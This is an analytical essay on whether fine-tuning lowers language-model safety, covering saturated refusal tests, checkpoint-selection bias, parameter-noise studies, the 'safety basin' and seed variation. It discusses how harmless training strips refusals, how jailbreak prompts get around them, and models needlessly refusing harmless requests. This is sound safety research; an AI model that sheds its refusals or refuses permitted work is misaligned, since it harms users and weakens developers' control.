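When a model refuses every request on a harmful-request test, fine-tuning can only leave its refusal rate unchanged or lower it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes an experiment in which deliberately harmful training cut that rate from 100% to about 1%.

The neutral band makes this worse. The starting model in the first example refuses 96 of 100 requests, so the largest possible gain is 4 points. At that refusal rate, measurement noise alone gives a 95% band of about 5 points either way. Even a fine-tune that refuses everything can't count as beneficial, so the beneficial share must be zero. With 1,000 requests, the band shrinks to under 2 points and a gain becomes detectable, though the largest possible gain is still only 4 points.

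*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a saturated test as one that no longer separates the top models and on which their scores are close to the highest anyone achieves. A saturated refusal test can still detect damage, but it can't detect improvement, such as refusals that have become harder to circumvent with clever wording. A fairer comparison would use harder requests, on which the starting model fails reasonably often. The starting model that Kwak and colleagues used had some room to improve, which is why careful training settings could make it safer.

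### Picking the best checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often release the one with the best test score. Part of a winning score is usually luck. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 3.7 points better than it is, on average, because the expected maximum of 20 such noise values is 1.87 standard deviations above their mean. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) tabulates this expected maximum in a slightly different form.

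Now suppose that checkpoint becomes the starting model, and researchers compare new fine-tunes with its winning score. Even if the fine-tunes change nothing, they will appear to lose 3.7 points on average. This is regression to the mean, in which an extreme score that is partly luck tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. With a neutral band of 5.5 points, which would suit two independent scores with this noise, about one in five of these unchanged models would look harmful and practically none would look beneficial.

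The 3.7-point figure is probably too high for most real tests. Developers usually give every checkpoint the same requests, so an easy set raises all the scores together and doesn't favor any one checkpoint. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) studied automated model selection on 58 datasets and found a bias of 0.27 accuracy points at the largest search budget, about a fifth of what a standard bound for independent noise allowed. But small tests can produce large errors. In the instruction-rewriting experiments, Hu and Tang found that the final scores overstated performance by 13 to 20 points when every choice was based on the same 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256 items.

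The remedy is to score the starting model again on new requests, along with the fine-tunes. This removes the luck in the measurement but keeps any real advantage the checkpoint had. If s is the standard deviation of the real differences between checkpoints and e that of the noise, the expected share of the winner's lead over the average checkpoint that is real is

s² / (s² + e²)

With s and e both 2 points, the best of 20 checkpoints scores 5.3 points higher than the average one, and about half of that lead remains after rescoring. A fine-tune could still remove some of that half if it disturbs whatever chance features made the checkpoint good. That loss should count as harm because the model would actually be worse.

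The share of variation between runs that is real, rather than noise, differs from case to case. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) trained many image classifiers that differed only in their seeds, and scored each on two halves of a test set. Some pairs differed by more than a percentage point on the full test, but a classifier's score on one half almost completely failed to predict its score on the other, so the differences were nearly all noise. By contrast, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated fine-tunes of a language model with new seeds and found that the variance between runs was about twice the variance from the choice of test questions. The share can also change with the score used, even for the same runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) rescored agents trained to act in small simulated worlds. For one type of agent, noise explained 16% of the variance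 in final success between seeds, but 76% of the variance in a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task.

Refusal tests can mislead in the same way. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a test with 10 requests showed the refusal rate falling by 10 points as a model trained on its own outputs. The drop disappeared with 50 requests, but that test could only rule out changes of more than about 11 points, so it did not show that safety was unaffected.

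Selection can also favour the fine-tunes. If people publish only the best-scoring of several attempts, fine-tuning looks more beneficial than it is, because the best scores are partly due to luck. An ensemble of published models may contain both biases, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

### How the score can reverse the sign

Many ordinary fine-tunes train a model to answer whatever the user asks. If it becomes more willing to answer everything, it will do worse on harmful requests and better on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) contains a neat example. As a comparison for a new defence, the researchers took an unprotected model and fine-tuned it on 2,000 sensitive-sounding but harmless prompts with suitable answers. They tested refusals before and after:

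| Measure | Before | After | Alignment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 100% | 90% | −10 points |
| Safe prompts refused | 24% | 14% | +10 points |

If the score gives weight w to unsafe prompts and 1 − w to safe ones, the alignment effect in points is

−10w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 20w

The fine-tune is harmful if w is above one half and beneficial if it is below. With equal weights, the model makes the right choice 88% of the time both before and after the fine-tune, so there is no net effect. The training data dealt with borderline requests, so a fine-tune on contracts might not trade one error for the other so evenly. The starting model also already had the best possible score on unsafe prompts but was well short of it on safe ones, so only the score on safe prompts could improve.

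One could reasonably give unsafe prompts more weight, since helping someone build a weapon is worse than refusing to explain how to kill a wasp. But users make far more harmless requests than harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures both kinds of error together, and an audit of published fine-tunes, covered later, uses four axes.

Refusal is also an imperfect measure of harm, because a model can comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares fine-tuned models' compliance rates with their rates of harmful answers, and gives examples of incoherent replies whose safety can't be judged reliably. *SafeTune* (2026), which introduces software for measuring and repairing safety losses, warns that its fine-tuned models' lower refusal rates are not evidence of new hazardous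 knowledge, since the models may only have become more likely to reveal what they had already learned.

### Whether recently trained traits are the easiest to lose

There is also an argument that fine-tuning should usually harm alignment whatever the dataset. Developers add alignment near the end of training, using far less data than they used to teach the model language and facts, so further training should erode alignment first. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) uses the term "elasticity" for the tendency to return to earlier behaviour. The researchers saved checkpoints while fine-tuning pretrained models, then compared training them towards later checkpoints with training them back towards earlier ones. Going back produced a lower training loss for every model and dataset they tried. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the same theory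 and attributes elasticity to the much larger volume of pretraining data.

That explanation is about the amount of data rather than its timing, and the two are hard to separate when alignment training both uses less data and comes later. The type of answer may matter as well. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that models lose refusals easily because refusals are so formulaic. Half of one model's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". In their experiments, models learned a fixed refusal about as fast as an unrelated fixed sentence, as if they were memorising a string. The researchers then trained models either on blunt refusals or on natural replies that explained why the particular request was harmful, before fine-tuning them further. Both kinds of safety training came at the same stage, so recency can't explain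 a difference between them.

The natural replies left the models safer at the end, but the evidence that they last longer is mixed:

| Starting model and safety data | Safety training | Harmful replies before further fine-tuning | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Do Not Answer | Blunt refusals | 49% | 75% | 26 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Do Not Answer | Natural replies | 29% | 59% | 30 points |
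| Mistral-7B, SorryBench | Blunt refusals | 24% | 87% | 63 points |
| Mistral-7B, SorryBench | Natural replies | 11% | 70% | 60 points |

With Qwen, the model trained on natural replies lost slightly more safety because it started out safer. In a third pairing, natural replies did better on both measures. All the models became much less safe, so the style of the refusals seems to explain at most part of the drop.

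If fine-tuning erodes whatever a model learned last, it will remove recent faults as well as recent improvements, so recency alone also doesn't determine whether fine-tuning improves or worsens the score. Needless refusals, for example, are probably a by-product of late safety training too, and in the example above they fell by as many points as the useful ones. The dataset also matters. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* argues that the pull towards earlier behaviour is strongest for examples that the aligned model predicts badly. Two harmless datasets of the same size could therefore do different amounts of damage to the same model.

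## Adding random noise to the parameters

Different datasets do different damage, so one way to simplify the problem is to leave the dataset out and change the parameters directly. Draw one random number per parameter from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiply them all by a noise scale σ, add them to the starting model and score the result:

θ′ = θ + σv

Here v is the list of random numbers. Each new seed gives a new v, so this ensemble needs only a starting model, a noise scale and seeds. Nobody has to decide how often to draw medical rather than legal datasets. It also involves no training, so Gan and Isola could score 1,000 noisy copies of a model.

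### Equal noise and layer-scaled noise

Adding equal normal noise to every parameter changes small parameters proportionally more than large ones, even though the noise is equally likely to point in any direction. If one layer's parameters are typically around 0.02 and another's around 0.1, noise of 0.005 changes the first layer by about 25% and the second by about 5%.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, scaled the noise to each layer instead. For layer i they added

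α · ‖θ_i‖ · v_i / ‖v_i‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). With α = 0.1, every layer changes by 10% of its own length. Their reason is that the scale of a layer can be arbitrary. In some networks, one can multiply one layer by a constant and divide another by it without changing any output. Equal noise would affect those two versions differently, although they behave identically.

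The same problem arises in the cube factory example, where a uniform distribution over side lengths isn't uniform over volumes. Gan and Isola used equal noise, so their noise scale of 0.005 can't be compared directly with Peng and colleagues' α. The two ensembles could also contain different shares of harmful samples for the same model.

Noise with the same standard deviation σ also moves large models further than small ones, because the noise vector's length is about σ√n, where n is the number of parameters. With σ = 0.005, the length is about 112 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and about 890 for one with 32 billion.

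### What a random step should do to alignment

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, calculated what ordinary fine-tuning would do to alignment if it were a random step. They meant this as a null model, a baseline to contrast with real fine-tunes. For a skill such as refusing harmful requests, their score is the average log-probability that the model assigns to ideal answers:

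u(θ) = E[log π_θ(y | x)]

Here x is a prompt, y is an ideal answer to it, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability of that answer. The alignment loss is the starting model's score minus the changed model's, so it is an alignment effect with the sign reversed.

For a small change Δθ, the loss is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher matrix, which records how strongly the model's answers respond to a small movement in each direction. One can always choose n perpendicular directions in which this becomes a simple sum. If the change moves the model a distance x_j in direction j, and λ_j is the sensitivity in that direction, the loss is

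½ (λ_1 x_1² + λ_2 x_2² + … + λ_n x_n²)

Now take a step of total length η in a random direction. The squares x_j² add up to η², and no direction is special, so each of them averages η²/n. Substituting that gives the theorem:

expected loss ≈ (η² / 2n) · Tr(F)

where Tr(F), the trace, is the sum of all the sensitivities.

The average damage from a random step is tiny if only a few directions matter. Suppose 100 directions in a model with 7 billion parameters affect refusals, all with the same sensitivity λ. A step of length η straight along one of them does ½λη² of damage, while a random step of the same length does 70 million times less on average. There is some evidence that alignment depends on a small part of the model. Springer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which modifying a particular 3% of the parameters destroyed a model's safety, while modifying a random 3% had a negligible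 effect.

The reassurance depends on holding the total length η fixed, however. Experiments with equal noise fix σ instead, and then η² is about σ²n. The n cancels:

expected loss ≈ ½ σ² · Tr(F)

Having more parameters doesn't by itself protect a model from noise of a given scale. Noise can wreck a model even though hardly any of it points in a sensitive direction, because the noise vector is so long. A fair comparison between noise and a fine-tune would give both parameter changes the same length.

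### Why the theorem leaves no room for improvement

Springer and colleagues assume that the starting model is optimal, meaning that its probabilities already match the ideal ones. The alignment loss then equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answer probabilities before and after the random step. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero if they match and positive otherwise. A random step can therefore never reduce the loss, so the assumption alone makes the share of beneficial steps zero. This corresponds to an organism already at the optimum in Fisher's geometric model.

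They call this assumption stronger than necessary, and their appendix replaces it with a weaker one:

loss ≥ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ − C‖Δθ‖³

for some constant C. This still leaves almost no room for improvement. If the score had any slope at the starting model, a small step uphill would gain an amount proportional to the step's length. The condition caps gains at a multiple of the length cubed, which is far smaller for short steps. The starting model must therefore still sit at a point where the score has no slope.

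Real models probably aren't at a maximum of the score, so the score has some nonzero slope a. A random step of length η in direction g changes the score by about η(a · g), plus a curvature term that grows with η². For short enough steps the first term is larger, and it is as likely to be positive as negative, so about half of such steps should improve an imperfect model and about half should worsen it. But a · g is typically only about 1/√n of the size of a, where n is the number of parameters, so nearly all of these changes would be too small to measure. A better null prediction for an imperfect model is that short random steps are almost always neutral, with gains and losses about equally common among the rest.

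### Why training departs from the null

Ordinary fine-tunes often do much more than this. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on harmless data and had a judge model rate their replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
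| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 school maths problems (GSM8K) | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

Ten of the twelve fine-tunes made the model more harmful, and the other two left it practically unchanged. The Qwen runs used twice the learning rate of the Llama runs, which may partly explain the gap between the two models. Comparing the fine-tunes with noise of the same length added to these two models would have been a more direct test than comparing them with a theorem.

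The obvious explanation is that a gradient isn't random. If it points partly along a sensitive direction from the start, the distance the model moves along that direction grows in proportion to training time t, and the loss grows with t².

Springer and colleagues are more interested in fine-tunes whose gradient is at first perpendicular to every sensitive direction. These look safe, but the gradient changes as the model moves. For small t, the path is approximately

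θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

where g is the initial gradient and H describes how the gradient changes from place to place. The first term is harmless by assumption. The second can point into the sensitive directions, and the authors call this curvature coupling. If its strength is γ, measured in units that allow for the sensitivities, the model drifts a distance of ½γt² into them. This is the same formula as for an object falling from rest. The loss is half the square of that distance:

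loss ≈ ½ (½ γ t²)² = γ² t⁴ / 8

Doubling the training time would then multiply the loss by 16. A fine-tune could look safe for a while and then deteriorate quickly, without any sudden change in the training. Parameter noise can't produce this pattern because it is a single straight step.

The fourth-power law is less secure than the rest of the argument. Its proof relies on an approximation that holds only when t is small, but it also subtracts an error term proportional to t³, which is larger than t⁴ in that range. The experiments don't test the law either, because calculating γ for models of this size takes too much compute. They test a simpler overlap score, which measures how far a fine-tune has moved the model along sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated the harmless datasets from the dangerous ones, although it failed for one set of Alpaca examples that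 earlier researchers had identified as damaging. With LoRA, it showed no such clear pattern.

A bigger problem is that the theory of training still assumes the starting model has no room to improve, so it can only predict harm. In an imperfect model, curvature could bend the path towards better behaviour as well as worse. The argument gives a good reason to expect training to affect alignment more than noise does, but it doesn't establish whether fine-tuning usually harms alignment.

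Gröger and colleagues provide separate evidence that training is directed. They compared the main direction in which ordinary LoRA adapters pushed a model's internal activations with the main direction for their own constant-vector adapters. Across the same tasks and models, the cosine between the two directions averaged 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For LoRA adapters with random parameters, it was 0.06. These were knowledge and reasoning tasks, but training seems unlikely to be directed for those and random for everything else.

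### The safety basin

In an early study, Peng and colleagues measured how safety changes as noise increases. They tested four chat models current in 2024: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. For each model, they drew a random direction, moved the parameters along it in 20 steps from α = −0.5 to α = 0.5, and sent the model the first 80 prompts of AdvBench, a list of harmful requests. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained certain keywords.

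Safety stayed flat near the starting model and then collapsed almost like a step function. The researchers named the flat region the safety basin. All four models had one, but its width and depth varied, and larger models had wider basins.

With a step like this, the harmful share depends almost entirely on the range of noise. Suppose a model stays safe up to α = 0.2 in either direction and becomes harmful beyond that. If α is uniform between −0.2 and 0.2, none of the noisy models are harmful. Between −0.5 and 0.5, 60% are, and between −1 and 1, 80% are. Peng and colleagues chose 0.5 because models were completely broken beyond it. That is a sensible limit for a map, but it doesn't estimate how much models change in practice.

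The test could hardly have shown any improvement, because the unmodified models complied with at most 2.5% of the full list of 520 requests. However, Peng and colleagues collected jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) that attackers had developed against Llama-2 and Vicuna, and found that slight noise made them much less successful. Such prompts exploit the details of one set of parameters, so almost any change to the parameters can make them fail. The same small amount of noise would therefore count as neutral on ordinary harmful requests and beneficial on jailbreaks.

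Keyword matching is also a crude measure. One pretrained model without safety training appeared to refuse some requests because it repeated its instructions, which contained the keywords. Gibberish without a keyword would count as compliance, although Peng and colleagues report that the models still wrote fluently when their compliance was high.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) found that capabilities also have basins, mainly on tests where the model has to write out an answer. Peng and colleagues had earlier contrasted a sudden loss of safety with a gradual decline in capability. In Llama and Qwen models, the safety basin was as wide as the basin for basic capabilities, so noise strong enough to remove refusals would tend to break the model in other ways. In Mistral, the safety basin was significantly narrower. A benign filter that drops broken models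 would therefore remove most of the unsafe noisy copies of a Llama model, but might keep many unsafe copies of a Mistral model.

The basin is also wider in some directions than in others. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defined the alignment direction as the parameters of an aligned model minus those of its unaligned version. Llama-2-7B stayed safe over a long distance along that line, but quickly became unsafe in the direction that training on harmful examples had taken. This harmful direction was almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a cosine of about 0.0006. Being perpendicular can't be enough to make a change dangerous, though the paper concluded that fine-tuning should avoid perpendicular movement. Random directions are also nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction (about 0.008 in the paper's measurements), and models tolerate a fair amount of random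 noise. The danger must come from particular directions that training can find but that random noise almost never follows.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, are more pessimistic about noise. They report that even light noise, in the parameters or in the activations, can substantially weaken safety. They add equal noise rather than scaling it to each layer's length, which may explain part of the disagreement with Peng and colleagues. Their measure of fragility is

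E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ)

where f is the loss on safety examples and ρ is the noise scale. This is the mean effect of a noise ensemble with the sign reversed. They also show that developers can reduce it. After ordinary safety training, they repeatedly evaluate the model with a random vector added and then subtracted, and adjust the parameters according to the difference. A few such steps made models more robust to noise while preserving their safety. The mean effect of noise therefore depends partly on how the developer finished the training, and two starting models with the same refusal rate could have quite different values.

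### When noise seems to help

Gan and Isola found much more improvement, on tests of skill rather than safety. They define solution density as the probability that a noisy copy beats the starting model by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + σv) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where s is the test score. They used σ = 0.005. In terms of a neutral band from −b to b, the beneficial share is δ(b), apart from exact ties at the edge, and the harmful share is 1 − δ(−b).

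Their most striking figures use a margin of zero. They made 500 noisy copies each of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and counted those that matched or exceeded the starting model:

| Test | 0.5 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0% | 64% |
| Countdown (reaching a target number) | 8% | 60% |

Because the definition uses "at least", ties count as successes, so a model in a perfectly flat basin, where noise changes nothing, would have a density of 100%. If noise changed which questions a model got right but not its ability, a little over half of the copies would typically match or exceed the original. The figures of 60% and 64% aren't far above that. Gan and Isola write at one point that most random changes increase accuracy on some tasks, but this count doesn't establish that claim.

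Ties can't explain everything, because density at positive margins, such as 5 points, also rose with model size. But part of the improvement was superficial. The researchers' method picks the best 50 noisy copies and lets them vote on each answer. With a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, it gained 19.0% of the questions by fixing the format of answers that were already right and 12.3% by correcting wrong ones.

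The gains were also specific to particular tasks. Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, including maths, programming, story writing and chemistry, and found that the copies that did best on one task tended to do worse on others. Their measure of this, one minus the average correlation between the rankings, increased with model size. A low correlation only means that a copy's rank on one task is a poor predictor of its rank on another, and a low rank means doing worse than other noisy copies, not necessarily worse than the starting model. But if alignment traits behave similarly, noise that improves refusals could easily make a model less truthful, and a score based on only one of these traits would miss the change in the other.

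A small experiment in the same paper fits the earlier point about optimal starting models. Gan and Isola trained simple networks to continue curves, then tested noisy copies on straight lines. When the original network had trained on many kinds of curve, some noisy copies did better than the original. A network trained only on straight lines was already almost perfect, so noise couldn't help. Similarly, noise has little room to improve the score of a chat model that already refuses nearly every request on a safety test.

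### Getting the same gains without touching the parameters

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains from voting but doubt that these gains show anything about nearby parameters. They left the model unchanged and added noise to its logits, the raw scores it gives each possible next piece of text. Each "copy" received one fixed list of random numbers, which always made the same words slightly more likely and others slightly less likely. They then picked the 50 copies that did best on 200 examples and let them vote, as Gan and Isola had.

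On a set of competition maths problems, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 63.3% to 81.3%. Adding noise to all the parameters raised it to 74.7% with the same number of copies. Under Gan and Isola's original protocol, the two methods did not differ significantly in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better in three of the other six. On the stronger models, much of the gain came from voting itself. Sampling the unchanged model 50 times and taking the most common answer raised Countdown accuracy from 66.6% to 92.1%, slightly more than parameter noise did.

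Individual noisy copies were much less impressive. The best one gained 11 points on the examples used to choose it but only 2.4 on new ones, a drop that is usual when a copy is chosen for its high score. On 200 new Countdown problems, the starting model scored 67.7%, randomly chosen copies averaged 69.4% and selected copies averaged 69.7%, so selection added almost nothing.

Dufour and colleagues also give an example of how misleading a beneficial share can be. When they added noise to just one of several components in the model's first block, 92% to 98% of the copies scored higher than the starting model on the 200 selection examples. These shares may overstate how many mutations were beneficial, because every copy was compared with the same single score. If the starting model happened to do a little badly on those 200 problems, almost all of its copies would look better, however little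 the noise had changed them. To fix this, one would have to score the starting model on more questions, not test more copies.

None of this refutes Gan and Isola's measurements of density, and Dufour and colleagues say that useful structure near the starting parameters may still exist. Their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola found the highest densities in a model with 32 billion. Dufour and colleagues say the two methods are similar because a small change to the parameters mostly acts by shifting the logits. To test this, they used a linear approximation to predict which next words would change. The approximation was right for 90% of the changed words at a noise scale of 0.001, but only 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density at 0.005, so this explanation may not apply to their results.

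### What parameter noise can stand in for

Noise is a reasonable model of parameter changes that aren't aimed at anything in particular. Compression is probably the most useful example. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest value on a grid. If a group of parameters runs from −0.1 to 0.1 and the grid has 16 values, neighbouring values are about 0.013 apart and the rounding errors have a standard deviation of about 0.004, which is close to Gan and Isola's noise scale. With 256 values, the errors are about 17 times smaller.

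Random noise doesn't imitate rounding exactly. Rounding grids usually adapt to the size of the parameters, so noise scaled to each layer may be a better imitation than equal noise in every layer. Simple rounding also gives the same errors every time, so there is no seed to vary. Liu and colleagues measured each layer's sensitivity to rounding and to noise separately, which is safer than assuming that one predicts the other.

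Copying errors are the closest parallel to biological mutation, but random noise is an imperfect model of them. Noise changes every parameter slightly, whereas a storage fault typically flips a few bits, which changes a few parameters, sometimes enormously, and leaves billions of others alone. Digital copying is also very reliable, so such errors probably account for a negligible share of the differences between published models.

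Fine-tuning differs from adding random noise because the dataset gives the change a direction, and the gradient turns as the parameters change. Wang and colleagues observed that harmless data can push a model steadily along harmful directions. In Fisher's model, even a slight bias of this kind can outweigh everything else, and parameter noise has no such bias by construction. If noise is neutral for some model, that is therefore very weak evidence that fine-tuning it on contracts will be neutral too.

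Noise could still be useful as a control. Researchers could measure how far a fine-tune moved each layer, add random noise of the same length to the same layers of the starting model, and score the fine-tuned and noisy models on the same requests. If the fine-tune lost 10 points and the noisy models lost none, the size of the change could not have caused the drop.

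## Repeating a fine-tune with new seeds and settings

Parameter noise uses no dataset. The next simplest ensemble repeats training on one real dataset. In F = FT(M, D, R, S), the starting model M and the dataset D stay fixed, while the seed S and sometimes the recipe R vary. This suits a company that has already chosen its data and wants to know whether one good or bad result was luck.

### What the seed changes

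LoRA's correction to a matrix W is the product BA of two thin matrices. B usually starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first, while the seed fills A with random numbers. If G is the gradient for the whole matrix, the first step of plain gradient descent changes W by

ΔW = −η G AᵀA

The random matrix A projects the gradient G onto a low-dimensional subspace, which differs from seed to seed. But if the entries of A are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, then AᵀA averages to a constant times the identity matrix, so the first step averaged over many seeds points along −G. At least at the start of training, the updates from different seeds therefore vary around a direction set by the dataset.

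The seed also sets the order of the examples, which matters because each batch updates a model that earlier batches have changed. Some recipes use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step. Some randomness does not depend on the seed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) lists the non-determinism of graphics processors as one source.

Repeating a fine-tune with new seeds usually reuses the same data, even when a random process produced that data. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tests whether models pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits. Its five seeds per condition share one machine-generated dataset, so the error bars don't include the variation that would come from regenerating the data.

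The starting model also comes from a training run that could have turned out differently. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) analyses 125 fine-tunes of a small language model, made from 25 pretraining runs. The pretraining seed explains 38% of the variance on two language tests and 13% on a third, and the fine-tuning seed explains more on all three. For safety, the pretraining run may matter more than the fine-tuning seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) attribute 49% of the variance in how often models fail to refuse to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. Repeating a fine-tune from one starting model captures only the variance due to the post-training seed.

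### Two models, two datasets, five seeds

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Kathleen Fraser and three colleagues at Canada's National Research Council tested the effect of changing the random seed. They fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 question-and-answer pairs from each. For each combination of model and dataset, they trained LoRA adapters with five seeds for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.00002, saving a checkpoint after every epoch. This produced 100 checkpoints, and a control experiment produced another 50.

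A checkpoint's harmfulness score is the fraction of the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, ten from each of 44 categories, that it fulfilled. Another model judged whether it fulfilled each request. The tests used temperature 0, where the checkpoint always picks the most probable next word, and 0.7, where it picks partly at random.

Average harmfulness rose substantially for all four model-dataset pairs. With further epochs, it either kept rising or stayed at the higher level. The score still varied visibly with the seed, most of all for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, where it ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

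That 9-point range probably overstates the usual effect of a seed. Fraser and colleagues picked it out as the widest they saw, and it seems to come from the tests at temperature 0.7, where the answers vary randomly. With 440 requests and a score near 0.78, this variation alone gives a standard deviation of up to 2 points. The expected range of five such scores is 2.33 standard deviations, or up to about 4.6 points. So as much as half of the 9-point range could come from random variation in the answers rather than from the training.

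The design makes a rise in harmfulness more likely because the researchers used versions of Dolly and Alpaca from which an earlier team had removed safety-related questions. This was reasonable, since they wanted to measure fine-tuning without any safety training mixed in. But people who download the original datasets get those questions too, and a few examples of sensible refusals might preserve some safety.

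The other feature is the choice of starting models. The paper describes both as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the plain pretrained versions, and the developers publish instruction-tuned versions separately. If the researchers used the linked versions, the models had little refusal training to lose, and part of the rise may come from the models learning to answer questions at all. One possible sign of this is that the fine-tuned Llama, when asked for insults to use on a relative, produced an odd remark about the economy, which the judge counted as fulfilling the request.

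The result also didn't extend to a commercial model. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca with five seeds, the fine-tunes were on average safer than the starting model, although the scores varied a lot. According to OpenAI's training log, the company checks each fine-tuned model against its usage policies before releasing it, and the researchers suspect it also applies other safeguards during or after training. A dataset's measured effect on safety can therefore depend on what else the provider does.

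### Training a model on its own answers

The mechanics of fine-tuning, such as low-precision storage and the LoRA adapter, could damage safety regardless of what the examples contain. To test this, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but used Llama-3.2-1B to generate the answers. They then trained the same model on these answers, again with five seeds and five epochs.

The resulting models were much less harmful than those trained on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, safety improved after one epoch, then declined to slightly below its starting level. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the content or format of unfamiliar answers, and little from the mechanics of fine-tuning alone.

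There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose a model gives answer y to question x with probability π(y | x), and we sample its answers at exactly those probabilities. The average training gradient is then proportional to

Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to one. Each answer still pushes the parameters somewhere, but the pushes have no average direction. Human-written answers do push in a consistent direction, towards the style and content of whoever wrote them.

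Training a model on its own answers may be the closest that ordinary training comes to a random step. The match isn't exact because a finite set of answers still favors some direction. Repeated passes push the model further in that direction, which might be why safety declined after the first epoch.

### Why new seeds seldom change the sign

With the model, dataset and recipe fixed, one can write the alignment effect of a run as

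Δ = μ + e

where μ is the average over seeds and e is the deviation for one seed. New seeds change only e. If μ is large compared with the spread of e, nearly every run falls on the same side of zero, and the harmful share is close to 0% or 100%.

The table assumes that e is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points, which is roughly what a 9-point range over five seeds implies. It also assumes a neutral band of 5 points either way.

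| Average effect of the dataset (μ) | Harmful share | Beneficial share |
|---|---|---|
| −20 points | practically 100% | practically 0% |
| −10 points | 89% | practically 0% |
| −5 points | 50% | 1% |
| −2 points | 23% | 4% |
| 0 points | 11% | 11% |

We would mainly learn from a harmful share of 89% over seeds that this dataset lowers the score by about 10 points, not how common such datasets are. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* shows how much the choice of dataset can matter. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 16% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on Dolly and 18% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. It complied with 0% or 0.2% after training on similar-sized samples of a third instruction dataset, ORCA.

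The normal distribution may also be a poor fit. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three runs of one recipe scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on reasoning questions in Greek. This looks more like a recipe that occasionally fails than like symmetric scatter, though three runs are too few to establish how often it fails. If safety training failed in the same way, the average over seeds could look acceptable even though a minority of runs caused most of the harm.

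### One hundred checkpoints, four pairs

Counting all 100 of Fraser and colleagues' main checkpoints as evidence that fine-tuning usually harms safety would be pseudoreplication, which means treating related observations as if they were independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* gives the example of a simulated network that carries a million packets in one run. The packets share a layout and a seed, so they amount to one experimental unit observed a million times. Confidence intervals that ignore this can be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

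The checkpoints after epochs 1 to 5 of a run are the same model at successive stages of training. The five runs for each pair share a starting model and a dataset, and the four pairs use only two datasets.

Suppose that every checkpoint was worse than its starting model, and that we want to know the harmful share h among random fine-tunes. If n independent draws are all harmful, the lowest value of h compatible with that at 95% confidence satisfies hⁿ = 0.05. The answer depends heavily on what we count as a draw:

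| What counts as one draw | Number of draws | Lowest compatible harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 100 | 97% |
| Training run | 20 | 86% |
| Pair of model and dataset | 4 | 47% |
| Dataset | 2 | 22% |

With four draws, we can't even rule out that most fine-tunes are harmless. The last two rows still overstate the evidence, because nobody drew these two datasets at random, and earlier researchers had already reported that both damage safety.

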